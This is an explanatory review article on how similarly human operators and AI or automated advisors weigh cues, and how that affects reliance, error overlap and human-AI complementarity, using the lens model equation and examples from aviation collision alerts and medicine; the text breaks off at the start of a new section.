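# How Cue Agreement Between Operators and AI Advisors Affects Reliance

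## What does it mean for an operator and an advisor to weigh the same cues?

Many people who make consequential decisions now get advice from a machine that assesses the same case. A pilot has a collision alert, and a doctor may have a program that reads the same scan. The person is the operator and the machine is the advisor. Both weigh evidence about the case, and cue agreement is how similarly they weigh it. Research on cue agreement draws on aviation psychology, the psychology of judgment and recent work on AI-assisted decisions. It covers two questions that are easy to confuse: whether cue agreement changes how often people follow advice, and whether it changes how well they tell good advice from bad.

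An operator and an advisor can weigh the same cues differently, as when two airliners land side by side in cloud on runways less than a mile apart. Each crew sees the other aircraft only as a symbol on a display, and if that aircraft drifts out of its lane, the pilot has to decide when to break off the landing. In *Pilot Non-Conformance to Alerting System Commands During Closely Spaced Parallel Approaches* (Pritchett and Hansman, 1997), people watching such a display reacted at an average sideways distance of 1,346 feet, and the figure was similar for intruders that closed fast and those that closed slowly. The collision alert that airliners carry, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), instead estimates the time left before a collision by dividing the distance to the other aircraft by the speed at which the gap is closing.

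Suppose an intruder is 2,000 feet off to the side and closing at 200 feet per second, which leaves ten seconds. A pilot who waits for the gap to shrink to about 1,350 feet will wait three more seconds and have fewer than seven left. An alert based on time can sound at once, while the gap on the display still looks safe to the pilot. If the intruder is instead at 1,300 feet and closing at only 20 feet per second, the pilot reacts but the alert stays silent, because more than a minute remains.

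Distance and closing speed are cues, pieces of information that help a judge estimate something nobody can see directly, in this case the danger of a collision. A cue's weight is how much the judgment changes when that cue changes and the others stay the same. If the closing speed doubles while the distance stays at 2,000 feet, the time-based alert comes sooner but the pilot's judgment hardly changes, so closing speed has a large weight for the alert and a weight near zero for the pilot. A judgment policy consists of the cues a person or machine uses, their weights, and the rule that combines them. The rule matters as well as the weights. TCAS, for example, divides one cue by another instead of adding up points for each.

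### The lens model

Describing a judge by cues and weights goes back to Egon Brunswik, a psychologist of perception who studied how people see the size or distance of objects when the eye receives neither directly. The eye receives colour, clarity and the size of an image on the retina, and each of these can mislead. Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues recount in *Brunswik's Lens Model* that Brunswik built on an earlier analogy by his colleague Fritz Heider, in which the cues stand between the object and the observer like a lens.

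The lens has the thing to be judged, called the criterion, on one side and the judgment on the other, with the cues between them. A line from each cue to the criterion shows how well the cue indicates it, and a line from each cue to the judgment shows how much weight the judge gives it. Judges tend to do well when the weight they give each cue matches how well it indicates the criterion. The cues are also correlated to some degree. For example, a patient with a fever often has a fast pulse too.

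Kenneth Hammond, a student of Brunswik, extended the model from perception to professional judgment. Dhami and Mumpower (2018), in *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*, describe his early work, in which ten clinical psychologists estimated the intelligence of 78 patients from their responses to the Rorschach inkblot test. Hammond compared the estimates with the patients' IQ test scores. The comparison showed how accurate the clinicians were and partly explained why, since some relied on uninformative cues and others neglected informative ones.

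In the 1960s Hammond added a second judge, so that two people judged the same thing from the same cues. He could then study what each learned about the other (how their partner would answer) and from the other (what they could infer about the task from their partner's answer). Learning from someone depends on learning about them, since an answer is hard to use without some idea of how the other person reached it. Dhami and Mumpower report that in one of the original studies, partners predicted each other's answers quite well, and their policies grew more alike as they worked together.

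The second judge in this arrangement doesn't have to be human. *Measuring the fit between human judgments and automated alerting algorithms* (2003) applied the lens model to aircraft collision detection and identified how people's judgments resembled and differed from those of candidate alerting algorithms. An accompanying equation quantifies such comparisons. However, a policy in this sense describes only behaviour. If a doctor and a program give temperature the same weight, their judgments change by the same amount when the temperature does, but their internal processes may have nothing in common.

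### Three things that go by the name of agreement

"Agreement" between an operator and an advisor can mean three things, and people often don't specify which. Cue agreement means that they have similar judgment policies. Output agreement means that they reach the same conclusion on a case, whatever cues each of them used. Error overlap is the extent to which they are wrong on the same cases. Any of these can occur without the other two.

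- **Cue agreement alone.** A doctor and a program both judge whether a patient has a serious infection, and both give temperature and pulse the same weights. Ten hours into a shift, the doctor applies those weights unevenly and sends home a borderline patient whom the program flags. The policy is the same and the answers differ, so only one of them can be wrong.
- **Output agreement alone.** The doctor goes by temperature and the program by a blood test. An infected patient has both a fever and an abnormal result. Both answers are "infection", and both are right.
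- **Error overlap alone.** A patient is short of breath. The doctor, going by swollen ankles, concludes that it is heart failure. The program, going by the X-ray, returns pneumonia. The patient has a blood clot in the lung.

The last case can occur only when there are at least three possible answers. If there are only two, judges who are both wrong must have given the same answer, so error overlap implies output agreement.

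Dhami and Olsson (2008), in *Evolution of the interpersonal conflict paradigm*, call the first two cases false disagreement, where judges share a policy but apply it inconsistently, and false agreement, where their answers match although their policies don't. Correlated cues make false agreement likely. If fever and the blood test usually go together, a judge who uses one will usually match a judge who uses the other. False disagreement appeared in Hammond's line of experiments on conflict, in which researchers trained two people to rely on different cues and then asked them to settle on joint answers. The partners' policies converged, but they still disagreed almost as much as before because each dropped the old policy faster than they mastered the new one.

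Experimenters can also separate a recommendation from the reasons for it. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) gave 121 people three AI advisors on everyday moral dilemmas. One argued from the person's own values but recommended the opposite of what those values favoured, one recommended the favoured option for other reasons, and one matched the person's values and recommended the favoured option. People most often said they would consult the advisor that shared their values but recommended the opposite option (40% of choices). Values are not cues, and these dilemmas have no agreed correct answers, so the result shows which advisor people prefer but can't show whether they would use it well.

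How much a second opinion can help depends on error overlap, meaning how often both parties are wrong on the same questions. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, had people and an AI model answer the same 3,957 questions, on matters such as whether a statement was deceptive or a planned action unsafe. Committees of three people were right on 62.5% and the model on 65.3%. Only the committee was right on 12.7% of the questions, and only the model on 15.5%, so someone who always knew which of them to believe would have scored 78%. Similar accuracy is therefore a poor guide to error overlap and to how much each party can correct the other. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) describes a person and a machine with highly correlated errors as sharing blind spots.

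### Trust, reliance and the trouble with counting

Trust is an attitude, roughly the expectation that an advisor will help when the outcome is uncertain, while reliance is the behaviour of acting on its advice. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out that the two don't always go together. A person may have to rely on a system they distrust. A person may also trust a system highly just because its answers tend to match their own, which is a worry with an advisor built to resemble its operator. People may also be willing to consult an advisor but not to let it act for them. When Park and colleagues moved from asking whom people would consult on a new task to asking whom they would allow to act for them, the share who chose no advisor rose from 12% to 38%.

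Reliance is appropriate when the operator follows right advice and rejects wrong advice. Over-reliance is following wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting right advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports how often each of these four outcomes occurred. In its experiment, 240 people judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable, with advice from an AI that was right on 75% of the cars. Some saw only the AI's overall verdict (the plain display). Others also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the technical details, with a written explanation for each (the full display). Each cell below gives one outcome's share of all decisions, first with the plain display and then with the full one.

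| | Advice is right | Advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Person follows it** | Appropriate reliance: 50.8% → 58.0% | Over-reliance: 14.1% → 16.1% |
| **Person rejects it** | Under-reliance: 24.2% → 17.0% | Appropriate reliance: 10.9% → 8.9% |

The full display raised the rate at which people followed the AI's advice from about 65% to 74%, and correct decisions rose from 61.8% to 66.9%. But people did not get better at spotting bad advice. They rejected 43.8% of the wrong advice with the plain display and 35.4% with the full one, a drop that could be chance, since rejections of wrong advice did not differ detectably across the study's four displays. Accuracy rose because the AI was usually right, so following it more often produced more correct answers. Someone who always followed it would have scored 75%, higher than either group. If people kept following right and wrong advice at these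 rates, the full display would lower accuracy with any advisor that was right less than about 47% of the time.

Participants in this experiment saw the advice before they answered, so some of those who "followed" it would have given the same answer without it. This problem is greatest when cue agreement is high, because an advisor that weighs cues as the operator does will match the operator's answers more often even if the operator ignores it. Many researchers therefore record one judgment before the advice appears and another after it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out a scheme of this sort that counts only advice that contradicts the first judgment. Over-reliance then means giving up a right answer for a wrong one, and under-reliance means keeping a wrong answer despite right advice. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten took this approach and ten scored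 final decisions without regard to participants' first judgments.

Counting only opposing advice leaves out cases in which the operator and advisor gave the same wrong answer from the start. The advice changes no answer in these cases, but it may still do harm by ending the search for a better one. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered questions with help from two AI systems. When one system confirmed a team's wrong answer, the team failed to take up correct advice 64.5% of the time. This is an effect of output agreement, which doesn't show whether the system weighed the clues as the team did.

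### Two rival expectations

There are reasons to expect cue agreement to reduce both under-reliance and over-reliance. An operator who uses the same cues as the advisor can roughly predict the advice, understand the reasons for it, and notice when it doesn't fit. In the airliner case, where the cues differ, a pilot who checks a time-based alert against sideways distance sees no danger, and then either loses seconds or overrides a correct alert. Pritchett and Hansman argue that the checking alone can delay a response, even when the pilot complies.

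The opposite expectation is that shared cues lead people to accept errors they would have made themselves. Suppose the doctor and the program both rely on the same thermometer, which reads two degrees too high. Both conclude that there is an infection, and when the doctor checks the advice against the temperature, it seems correct. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) model this problem mathematically in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*. They treat the person's and the AI's evidence as two overlapping sets of cues. A person who ignores the overlap counts the shared evidence twice, and if the overlap is large enough, a more capable AI can make that person less accurate. Overlap here means having the same pieces of evidence, which is not quite the same as cue agreement, because a program with its own thermometer could weigh temperature exactly as the doctor does and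 still reveal the fault. The model shows what would happen if people ignored the overlap, but the study's data, from people answering multiple-choice questions with an AI, could not establish how far people do ignore it.

Advice can itself increase error overlap. On the questions that the model got wrong, Shi and colleagues' committees were right 36.7% of the time unaided and 20.6% of the time when they chose from a list of answers the model had proposed. Their accuracy over all questions barely changed (62.5% unaided and 61.7% with the list). The comparison was observational and did not vary how closely the model's policy resembled the raters', so it does not show whether resemblance increases the overlap further.

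Both expectations predict that people will follow a similar advisor more often, so measuring only how often they follow it cannot show which expectation is right. The predictions differ when the advice is wrong, and then the source of the error may matter more than the amount of agreement. If an alert used only sideways distance and a software fault set it off while the neighbour was still in its lane, the pilot would see at a glance that something was wrong with the alert. But the same alert would miss the fast intruder at 2,000 feet, and the pilot, looking at the same distance, would see no reason to question its silence.

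## How is cue agreement measured?

Researchers infer a person's judgment policy from many judgments because they can't observe it directly. They show the person many cases with varying cues, record the answers, and fit a regression, an equation that predicts the answers from the cues and gives each cue a weight. Psychologists call this judgment analysis or policy capturing. It requires many cases. Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021), in *"Noise" and Social Judgment Theory*, describe a hiring study at an insurance company in which 16 managers each judged 200 profiles made up of 66 cues. With so many cues, a regression will fit some chance patterns in the data, so careful researchers also test the weights on cases they left out of the fitting.

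If the operator and the advisor both judge the same cases, the researcher can fit a regression to each and compare the two.

### The lens model equation

The standard comparison uses the lens model equation, which Kaufmann and colleagues trace to work published in 1964. It can compare a judge with the truth or with another judge. For an operator (1) and an advisor (2) it is:

r = G·R₁·R₂ + C·√(1 − R₁²)·√(1 − R₂²)

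- r is the correlation between the operator's judgments and the advisor's. It measures output agreement over the whole run of cases.
- R₁ and R₂ are the consistency of the operator and the advisor. Each is the correlation between a judge's actual answers and the answers that the judge's own fitted weights predict.
- G is the correlation between the two sets of predictions, that is, between what the operator and the advisor would answer if each applied their weights without a slip. This is the usual measure of cue agreement.
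- C is the correlation between the leftovers, the parts of each judge's answers that the weights fail to predict.

The equation multiplies G by both judges' consistency, so inconsistency can make r much lower even when G is perfect. The insurance managers' consistency ranged from 0.45 to 0.70. If two managers at 0.70 had exactly the same policy and nothing else in common, their judgments would correlate at only 0.49. Low output agreement is therefore weak evidence that two judges weigh cues differently. In *Modeling and analysis of a dynamic judgment task using a Lens Model*, Bisantz, Kirlik and colleagues (2000) found that participants in a command-and-control task had similar policies but performed differently because some carried out their policy more reliably than others.

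Many researchers drop the term containing C, which Doherty and colleagues describe as usually small enough to ignore. The term is exactly zero when the advisor simply adds up the measured cues with fixed weights, because R₂ is then 1. Dropping it is riskier with a more complex advisor. Suppose a doctor and a program each have a consistency of 0.8 and nearly identical weights (G = 0.98), and both also respond to blood pressure, which the researcher forgot to record. Without the C term, the expected r is 0.63. If the parts of their judgments that the recorded cues don't explain correlate at 0.5 because of blood pressure, the true r is 0.81.

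A low R is also ambiguous, because the judge may be erratic or may be following a steady rule that the regression can't represent. Repeating some cases helps distinguish the two, since only an erratic judge will change the answer. A study of university salaries that Doherty and colleagues recount included 25 repeats among its 175 staff profiles to check reliability.

Correlations also ignore differences in level. A program could weigh temperature and pulse exactly as the doctor does but flag patients at a much lower score. G would be 1, but the program would flag many patients whom the doctor would send home. Because an alert either sounds or doesn't, researchers also need to compare the program's threshold with the doctor's.

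### Different policies that look the same

Suppose a doctor and a program both score patients for infection from temperature and pulse, each expressed in standard deviations above or below the average patient. The doctor gives temperature a weight of 0.8 and pulse a weight of 0.4, while the program gives temperature 0.4 and pulse 0.8. How similar the two policies look depends on ρ, the correlation between temperature and pulse among the patients.

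The covariance of the two scores is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.8 + ρ(0.8² + 0.4²), which comes to 0.64 + 0.80ρ. Each score has a variance of 0.8² + 0.4² + 2ρ(0.8 × 0.4), or 0.80 + 0.64ρ. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives G:

G = (0.64 + 0.80ρ) / (0.80 + 0.64ρ)

The table shows the result for three values of ρ. The last column gives the share of patients whose two readings differ by at least two standard deviations, assuming the readings follow a bell curve.

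| Correlation between the cues | G | Patients whose readings are far apart |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 16% |
| 0.5 | 0.93 | 4.6% |
| 0.8 | 0.98 | 0.16% |

The weights are the same in every row. At a correlation of 0.8, a researcher could easily conclude from several hundred patients that the doctor and the program share a policy. Suppose the next patient takes a beta-blocker, a drug that slows the heart, and has a temperature one standard deviation above average and a pulse one standard deviation below. The doctor's score is 0.8 − 0.4 = +0.4, which points towards infection, and the program's is 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, which points away from it.

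G depends on the cases as well as the two policies, so a value from one hospital's routine patients may not hold for another's. Berndt Brehmer, who extended Hammond's conflict experiments in the 1970s, saw the same effect between people. Partners agreed more when the cues were correlated, even though their policies had moved less towards each other.

Researchers can separate the weights by constructing cases in which the cues vary independently. However, this produces combinations that the judge would rarely or never meet at work, and Brunswik wanted researchers to sample cases from the judge's real surroundings. Estimating how often an operator and an advisor will disagree requires real cases, but constructed ones are better for finding out what will happen in unusual cases.

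### Comparing people with alerting algorithms

The n-system lens model extends the comparison to any number of judges of the same event. In *Measuring the fit between human judgments and automated alerting algorithms*, Ann Bisantz and Amy Pritchett used it to reanalyse an existing collision experiment, treating both the participants and the candidate alerting algorithms as judges. This lets researchers measure agreement, consistency and policy match separately for each pairing of a person with an algorithm.

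Researchers had already examined the experiment with analysis of variance, which tests whether average results differ between conditions, such as different cockpit displays. The lens model analysis found the same main effects, and it showed more clearly what information people relied on and how the displays affected their judgments. People matched the algorithms in only some attributes, so a single label of "similar" or "different" would have hidden part of the result.

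As with temperature and pulse, the measurement depends on which cases the experiment includes. If every intruder closed at the same speed, time to collision and distance would rise and fall together, and a pilot who watched only distance would match a time-based alert perfectly. The experiment can show that the pilot and the alert use different cues only if it includes both fast and slow intruders, as Pritchett and Hansman's did.

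A designer can compare people's judgments with those of algorithms before installing anything, and use the results to choose an algorithm, change a display or plan training. The comparison measures only how similar the judgments are. An experimenter has to observe separately whether pilots follow an algorithm's advice once they have seen it.

### Human-Automated Judge Learning

Ellen Bass and Pritchett developed Human-Automated Judge Learning (HAJL), a method that covers both the resemblance between operator and advisor and the operator's response to advice. It adapts Hammond's experiments on what two people learn about and from each other, replacing one of the people with a machine. Bass described the method's three phases in the Brunswik Society's *Newsletter 2002* (2002).

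In the training phase, people learn the task without the machine. In the interactive learning phase, they judge each case, see the machine's judgment, and then give a revised judgment. In the prediction phase, they give their own judgment and predict the machine's.

Suppose a participant has to estimate the chance that two aircraft will come too close. The participant first estimates 40%, then sees the machine's estimate of 70% and revises to 55%. The conflict is the initial gap of 30 points, and the compromise is the move of 15 points towards the machine's estimate. Adaptation occurs if, over many cases, the participant's initial estimates get closer to the machine's before the machine's answer appears.

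In the prediction phase, the same participant might give an estimate of 50% and predict 55% for the machine, when the machine's estimate is 75%. The prediction is off by 20 points, and the participant assumes a gap of 5 points when the actual gap is 25. Bass and Pritchett (2009), in *Human–Automated Judgment Learning*, list assumed and actual similarity among the mechanisms the method can identify, along with consistency and knowledge of the task.

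Studies of cue agreement and reliance need to separate compromise, which is a response to advice on one case, from adaptation, which changes the operator's own policy. An operator who has worked with a machine for months may resemble it because they have been relying on it. If a researcher measures cue agreement at that point and finds that it correlates with reliance, the reliance may have led to the agreement. Recording the operator's policy in the training phase, before any contact with the machine, avoids this problem.

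Bass and Pritchett tried the method on a simplified air traffic task in which participants predicted conflicts between aircraft. They varied between participants whether the sensor data were noisy during training and whether the display included information about the machine's judgment strategy. Bass and Pritchett (2002) reported in *Human-Automated Judgment Learning* that participants tended to compromise with the machine over time. Men judged more accurately than women before the machine's answers were available, but the difference disappeared once they were. Bass and Pritchett (2008) reported in *Human-Automated Judge Learning* that the display information affected both conflict and compromise with the machine, and that participants learned from the machine over time.

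People who were more accurate on their own also predicted the machine's answers better. The 2002 report described this as a trend, and the 2008 report described it as a finding. These people may have predicted well without understanding the machine, because if it is usually right, anyone who can work out the right answers can predict most of the machine's answers. Cases where the machine errs would test understanding better.

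The 2002 report also found a trend for participants, or at least the more accurate ones, to overestimate how close their judgments were to the machine's, though it did not count this among its statistically significant results. The trend is still a reason to be careful with questionnaires that ask users how similar an AI's thinking is to their own. Such questions measure assumed similarity, which the HAJL result suggests can exceed actual similarity.

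Conflict and compromise show whether a participant is relying on the machine well only if the researcher calculates them separately for cases where the machine was right and cases where it was wrong.

### Machine-learning advisors

A collision alert follows a rule that its engineers can write down, but a machine-learning program may have millions of adjustable numbers, none of which corresponds to "the weight of temperature". One solution is to study the program as Hammond studied a clinician, by collecting its answers and fitting a regression to them.

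In *Whose Alignment?*, Weller and Barkett (2026) measured cue agreement between ten language models and the European Court of Human Rights, using 1,000 of the court's decisions on the right to a fair trial. They described each case by 45 yes-or-no cues, such as whether there had been a delay, and fitted the same kind of regression to the court's decisions and to each model's. They compared the weights by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of weights have the same proportions, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposed. The models' similarity to the court ranged from −0.21 to 0.84, and models with weights more similar to the court's also reached the same verdict more often.

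Cosine similarity and G can give different answers. In the temperature and pulse example, the cosine similarity of the two sets of weights is 0.80 whatever the correlation between the cues, while G rises to 0.98. But cosine similarity depends on good estimates of the weights, which are hard to get when cues are correlated. With two cues that correlate at 0.8, the margin of error on each weight is about 1.7 times as large as with uncorrelated cues. Weller and Barkett used a form of regression that makes the estimates more stable by shrinking them, but this tends to make the weights of correlated cues look more alike than they are.

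Their second study, on consumer credit, shows that two models can score almost the same on both measures and still rate very different shares of applicants as good risks. The sample had equal numbers of good and bad risks. GPT-5.4-mini and Grok 4.1 Fast, which come from different companies, were right on 48.3% and 48.8% of the cases, and their cosine similarities to the lender's past policy were −0.03 and −0.04. But one rated 68% of applicants a good risk and the other 37.5%.

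The regression described the credit models better than it described the lender. Given one approved and one rejected applicant, it correctly identified which was which 91% to 94% of the time for the models and 78% of the time for the lender. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) notes that language models are often more consistent than people in labelling tasks, and that people become less consistent as the number of cues grows. When an operator is compared with an AI, the operator's weights are therefore likely to be less certain.

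*Represented but misread* (2026) also applied the full lens model equation to language models that judged whether messages came from a person or an AI and whether reviews were truthful. After post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant, all the models judged long, detailed reviews truthful, although length and detail were almost unrelated to truthfulness in the data (a correlation of 0.03). They ignored first-person pronouns, the most informative single cue (−0.33). The study calculated G and the consistency terms on both the data used for fitting and held-out data, because the first calculation tends to overstate the fit.

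The overlap in evidence that Kong and colleagues model needs a separate measure, the share of the AI's cues that the person also has. If a doctor has 10 of the 20 cues relevant to a diagnosis and a program draws its cues at random from the same 20, the doctor will have about half of the program's cues, whether it draws 4 or 16. Drawing more cues makes such a program more capable but no more redundant. Programs with different training data or designs can still differ in overlap because they draw cues differently.

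### Feature attribution

Researchers can use feature attribution instead of fitting a regression to a program's answers. Feature attribution methods divide the program's output on one case among its inputs. A common version uses Shapley values, from game theory. It starts from the program's average score, adds the patient's cues one at a time, and records how much the score changes at each step. It then averages each cue's contribution over every possible order of the cues.

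Researchers estimate a cue's weight by averaging the size of its attributions over many cases, because a single attribution also depends on the patient. If a program gives pulse a large weight but the patient's pulse is average, pulse gets an attribution of zero for that patient. Image programs need a further step because their inputs are pixels. Someone has to decide whether a bright patch on a heat map over an X-ray corresponds to a finding a doctor would name, such as an enlarged heart.

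Attribution methods can also disagree about the same program, often because cues are correlated. Suppose a program scores patients by temperature alone, with a weight of 1. Temperature and pulse correlate at 0.8, and a patient is one standard deviation above average on both. One version of the Shapley method replaces each cue it hasn't yet revealed with values drawn at random from other patients. It assigns the whole score of 1 to temperature and nothing to pulse.

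Another version replaces the hidden cue with its expected value given the revealed one. If pulse is revealed first, the expected temperature rises to 0.8 and the score rises with it, so pulse is credited with 0.8 and temperature with the remaining 0.2. If temperature is revealed first, it is credited with the full 1 and pulse with 0. Averaging the two orders gives temperature 0.6 and pulse 0.4, even though the program never uses pulse.

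Both calculations are correct. Filling in at random shows which inputs the program computes with, and filling in by expectation shows how much each cue reveals about the score. But the choice of method can determine whether an operator and an advisor appear to agree. For a doctor who weighs temperature and pulse equally, the cosine similarity between the doctor's attributions and the program's for this patient is 0.71 when filling in at random and 0.98 when filling in by expectation. Researchers who report high cue agreement based on attributions need to say which method they used, and preferably whether the result holds under a different one.

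Researchers also can't test a doctor on thousands of altered patient cases, as these methods do with a program, so they can compute attributions only for a model fitted to the doctor's judgments. A doctor's regression weights and a program's attributions are different measures, so it is safer to fit the same kind of model, with the same cues, to both, as Weller and Barkett did.

### Policies that weights describe badly

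Using regression weights assumes that the effects of cues on a judgment add together. Past research mostly supports this as an approximation. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* cites evidence that linear models fit human judgments well and that non-linear parts usually account for little of the variation in those judgments.

English magistrates are an exception. In the Brunswik Society's *Millennium Issue* (2000), Mandeep Dhami reported three studies of how they decide whether to grant bail. A simple rule predicted their decisions better than two linear models did. The rule checks a few cues in order of their validity and stops at the first one that points to a punitive decision. Under such a rule a cue has no fixed weight, because it can decide one case and have no influence on another in which an earlier cue ended the search. Kaufmann and colleagues note that when cues don't combine by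 adding, it may be impossible to say how important any one of them is.

Taking logarithms makes some non-linear policies linear. A time-based collision alert divides distance by closing speed, so the effect of an extra 100 feet per second depends on how far away the intruder is. The logarithm of a quotient is a difference, so if the researcher takes logarithms first, the alert becomes a weighted sum in which the logarithms of distance and closing speed have equal and opposite weights. This works because the alert's formula is known. With a doctor or a neural network, the researcher has to guess the formula and check whether it predicts new cases.

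### Asking people for their weights

Operators' reports of which cues they use can be inaccurate, although asking for them would be much quicker than inferring the cues from judgments. The cues the magistrates reported using did not match those that predicted their decisions, and the magistrates under-reported their use of factors outside the law. In the study of university salaries, 40 staff said how much weight they had given each fact about a colleague. For all 40, the weights inferred from their judgments predicted their further decisions better than the stated weights.

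People may know more about their policies than they can put into numbers. Doherty and colleagues describe an experiment in which 40 accounting students rated 160 hypothetical job offers, each with 19 attributes. Eleven of the students later tried to pick their own weights out of a table of all 40 students' weights, and seven succeeded. A guess would have been right one time in 40. Doherty and colleagues compare this to the way people can hardly describe their own face in words but recognize it at once in a set of photographs.

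Stated and captured weights can also differ for reasons other than a lack of insight. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) points out that the person may have judged inconsistently, or the researcher may have measured different cues from the ones the person had in mind. For example, a doctor who claims to go by "how ill the patient looks" may be right, but the data may not include that cue.

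Knowing someone else's policy is harder still, even after long acquaintance. In a reenactment after a three-month strike at the Dow Chemical Company in 1971, negotiators from both sides rated 25 possible contracts and stated how much weight they thought they and a counterpart gave each issue. The weights they stated for themselves did not closely match those inferred from their ratings. They were also confident that they understood their counterparts after years of negotiating with them, but they were wrong.

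## What should an operator conclude when the advisor agrees or disagrees?

Suppose a doctor judges whether patients have an infection and then sees a program's answer. Half of the patients are infected, and the doctor and the program are each right 80% of the time. What the doctor should conclude from the program's answer also depends on the chance that both are wrong about the same patient. If their errors are independent, that chance is 20% of 20%, or 4%. If they err on exactly the same patients, it is 20%. It can also fall between these values, for example at 12%.

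If q is the chance that both are wrong, then only the doctor is wrong on 20% − q of patients, and only the program is wrong on another 20% − q. Both are right on the remaining 60% + q. With only two possible answers, they agree whenever both are right or both are wrong, so they agree on 60% + 2q of patients. The chance that an agreed answer is right is therefore (60% + q) / (60% + 2q).

| Both wrong (q) | They agree | Agreed answer is right | Program's errors on which the doctor's answer differs | Best accuracy the pair could reach |
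|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 68% | 94% | 80% | 96% |
| 12% | 84% | 86% | 40% | 88% |
| 20% | 100% | 80% | 0% | 80% |

The last column assumes that someone always knows whom to believe when the two disagree, so the pair fails only when both are wrong.

As the doctor's and the program's errors overlap more, agreement becomes more common and is weaker evidence that the answer is correct. The program's agreement should raise the doctor's confidence from 80% to 94% if their errors are independent, but not at all if they are identical. A doctor who assumed the errors were independent when they were identical would expect 6% of the agreed answers to be wrong, when the actual figure would be 20%.

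Disagreement is rarer when errors overlap, but in this example the doctor and the program are always equally likely to be right when they disagree. The doctor therefore has reason to doubt both answers but not to prefer either. Always keeping the first answer, always switching and tossing a coin all give 80% accuracy, whatever the value of q. To do better, the doctor needs evidence of who is right about this particular patient, such as another test result.

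This changes if one party is more accurate. Suppose the program is right 93% of the time and the doctor still 80%. If their errors are independent, the program is right in 77% of their disagreements. If the program errs only on patients whom the doctor also gets wrong, it is right in all of them. Shared errors therefore make agreement weaker evidence, but they can make disagreement a stronger reason to defer to the more accurate party.

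### Shared cues and shared errors

Cue agreement affects these numbers only through the errors it produces, and two judges with the same policy can still err on different cases. Suppose the doctor and the program share a policy that is right on 87.5% of patients, but each departs from it at random on one patient in ten. Each is then right 80% of the time, as before. They are both wrong on 11% of patients, close to the middle row of the table, even though their cue agreement is perfect.

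In this case every disagreement means that one of them has slipped, so a second look is worthwhile. If the doctor judges those patients again from scratch and uses the new answer, accuracy rises from 80% to about 85%. If the program never slips, every disagreement means that the doctor has, so the doctor should defer to the program.

Different weights can also make the operator's and advisor's errors overlap less, but how much less depends on the correlation between the cues. In the earlier example, the doctor and the program gave temperature and pulse opposite priorities. If each calls a patient infected when the score is above average, they will disagree on about 20% of patients when the two cues are uncorrelated, but on only 7% when the cues correlate at 0.8. Broomell and Budescu modelled the correlation between two judges in *Why Are Experts Correlated?* as a function of five things,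 including the judges' weights and reliability, and found that the correlation between the cues was central. When symptoms are correlated, a program that weighs them differently from the doctor may therefore be a much less independent check than the difference in weights suggests.

Judges who use different cues can also share errors, because some cases are hard for everyone. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) compared people's forecasts with a language model's. The people's errors and the model's correlated at 0.96 on forecasting questions and at 0.22 on the results of 43 social science experiments. Part of the 0.96 correlation probably reflects events nobody could have foreseen. If a person and a model both give an event a 30% chance and it happens, both are off by 70 percentage points, whatever cues they used.

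### How much a pair can gain

A person and a machine show complementarity when they do better together than either could alone. Some researchers also require the mixed pair to beat two people or two machines. *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) applied this stricter test to image recognition. In the study, 145 people and five neural networks sorted distorted pictures into 16 categories, such as bear or oven. A statistical model then combined the answers and confidence ratings of two participants or networks at a time, including mixed pairs.

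The model estimated the correlation between two judges' confidence after allowing for the true answer. It was about 0.4 between a person and a network, about 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks. Because of this lower correlation, pairs of a person and a network often did best. Even a network less accurate than a person could be a better partner for that person than a second person, provided the network's accuracy was fairly close to the person's. The higher the correlation between them, the closer their accuracy had to be. Steyvers and colleagues concluded that AI advice should be accurate and as independent of human judgment as possible.

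As an exception, they found that a higher correlation can improve the combination when one party is much weaker than the other. The weaker party's answer then mainly reveals the error both parties share. A statistical model can subtract that error, but an operator could hardly do so by intuition.

Shi and colleagues found a similar pattern in their AI safety questions. Errors correlated at 0.41 between people and a model, and at 0.60 between two models from different companies. The committees and the model were both wrong on 22% of the questions, compared with the 13% expected if their errors were independent. Correlated errors limit what an operator can gain by consulting a second AI. Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that a set of dependent sources provides only as much information as a smaller number of independent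 ones. For example, if estimates have errors of the same size that all correlate at 0.5, averaging two of them is equivalent to having 1.3 independent estimates, and averaging a hundred is equivalent to having slightly fewer than two.

These gains depend on knowing when to trust the person and when to trust the algorithm. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration* (2022) models the combined system with a weight for how much the person influences the answer, which can vary by type of case. If the combined error rate on each type of case lies between the person's and the algorithm's, a fixed weight cannot outperform the better of the two overall. To outperform both, the person must be better on some types of case and the algorithm on others, and the weight must shift toward whichever is better.

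Confidence can help an operator decide how much weight to give the advisor. If the doctor and the program each report how strong their evidence is, the strengths follow a bell curve, and someone combines them ideally, accuracy rises from 80% to about 88% when the errors are independent, and to about 82% in the middle row of the table. People tend to fall well short of this ideal. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, asked participants whether images made of random dots were mostly blue or mostly orange, with help from an aid that was right 93% of the time. They compared the results with seven strategies, ranging from ideal weighting to tossing a coin over each disagreement. Participants performed about as well as they would have using the two least efficient strategies, and they did no better when the aid also reported the strength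 of its evidence.

Choosing between the human and the AI answer is also hard to automate. Shi and colleagues tested rules for making this choice, most of them based on confidence, in 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and source. Even with the best-performing rule for each combination, accuracy averaged 0.3 percentage points below that of the better source alone, although perfect choices would have added more than ten points.

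### Cues that only one party has

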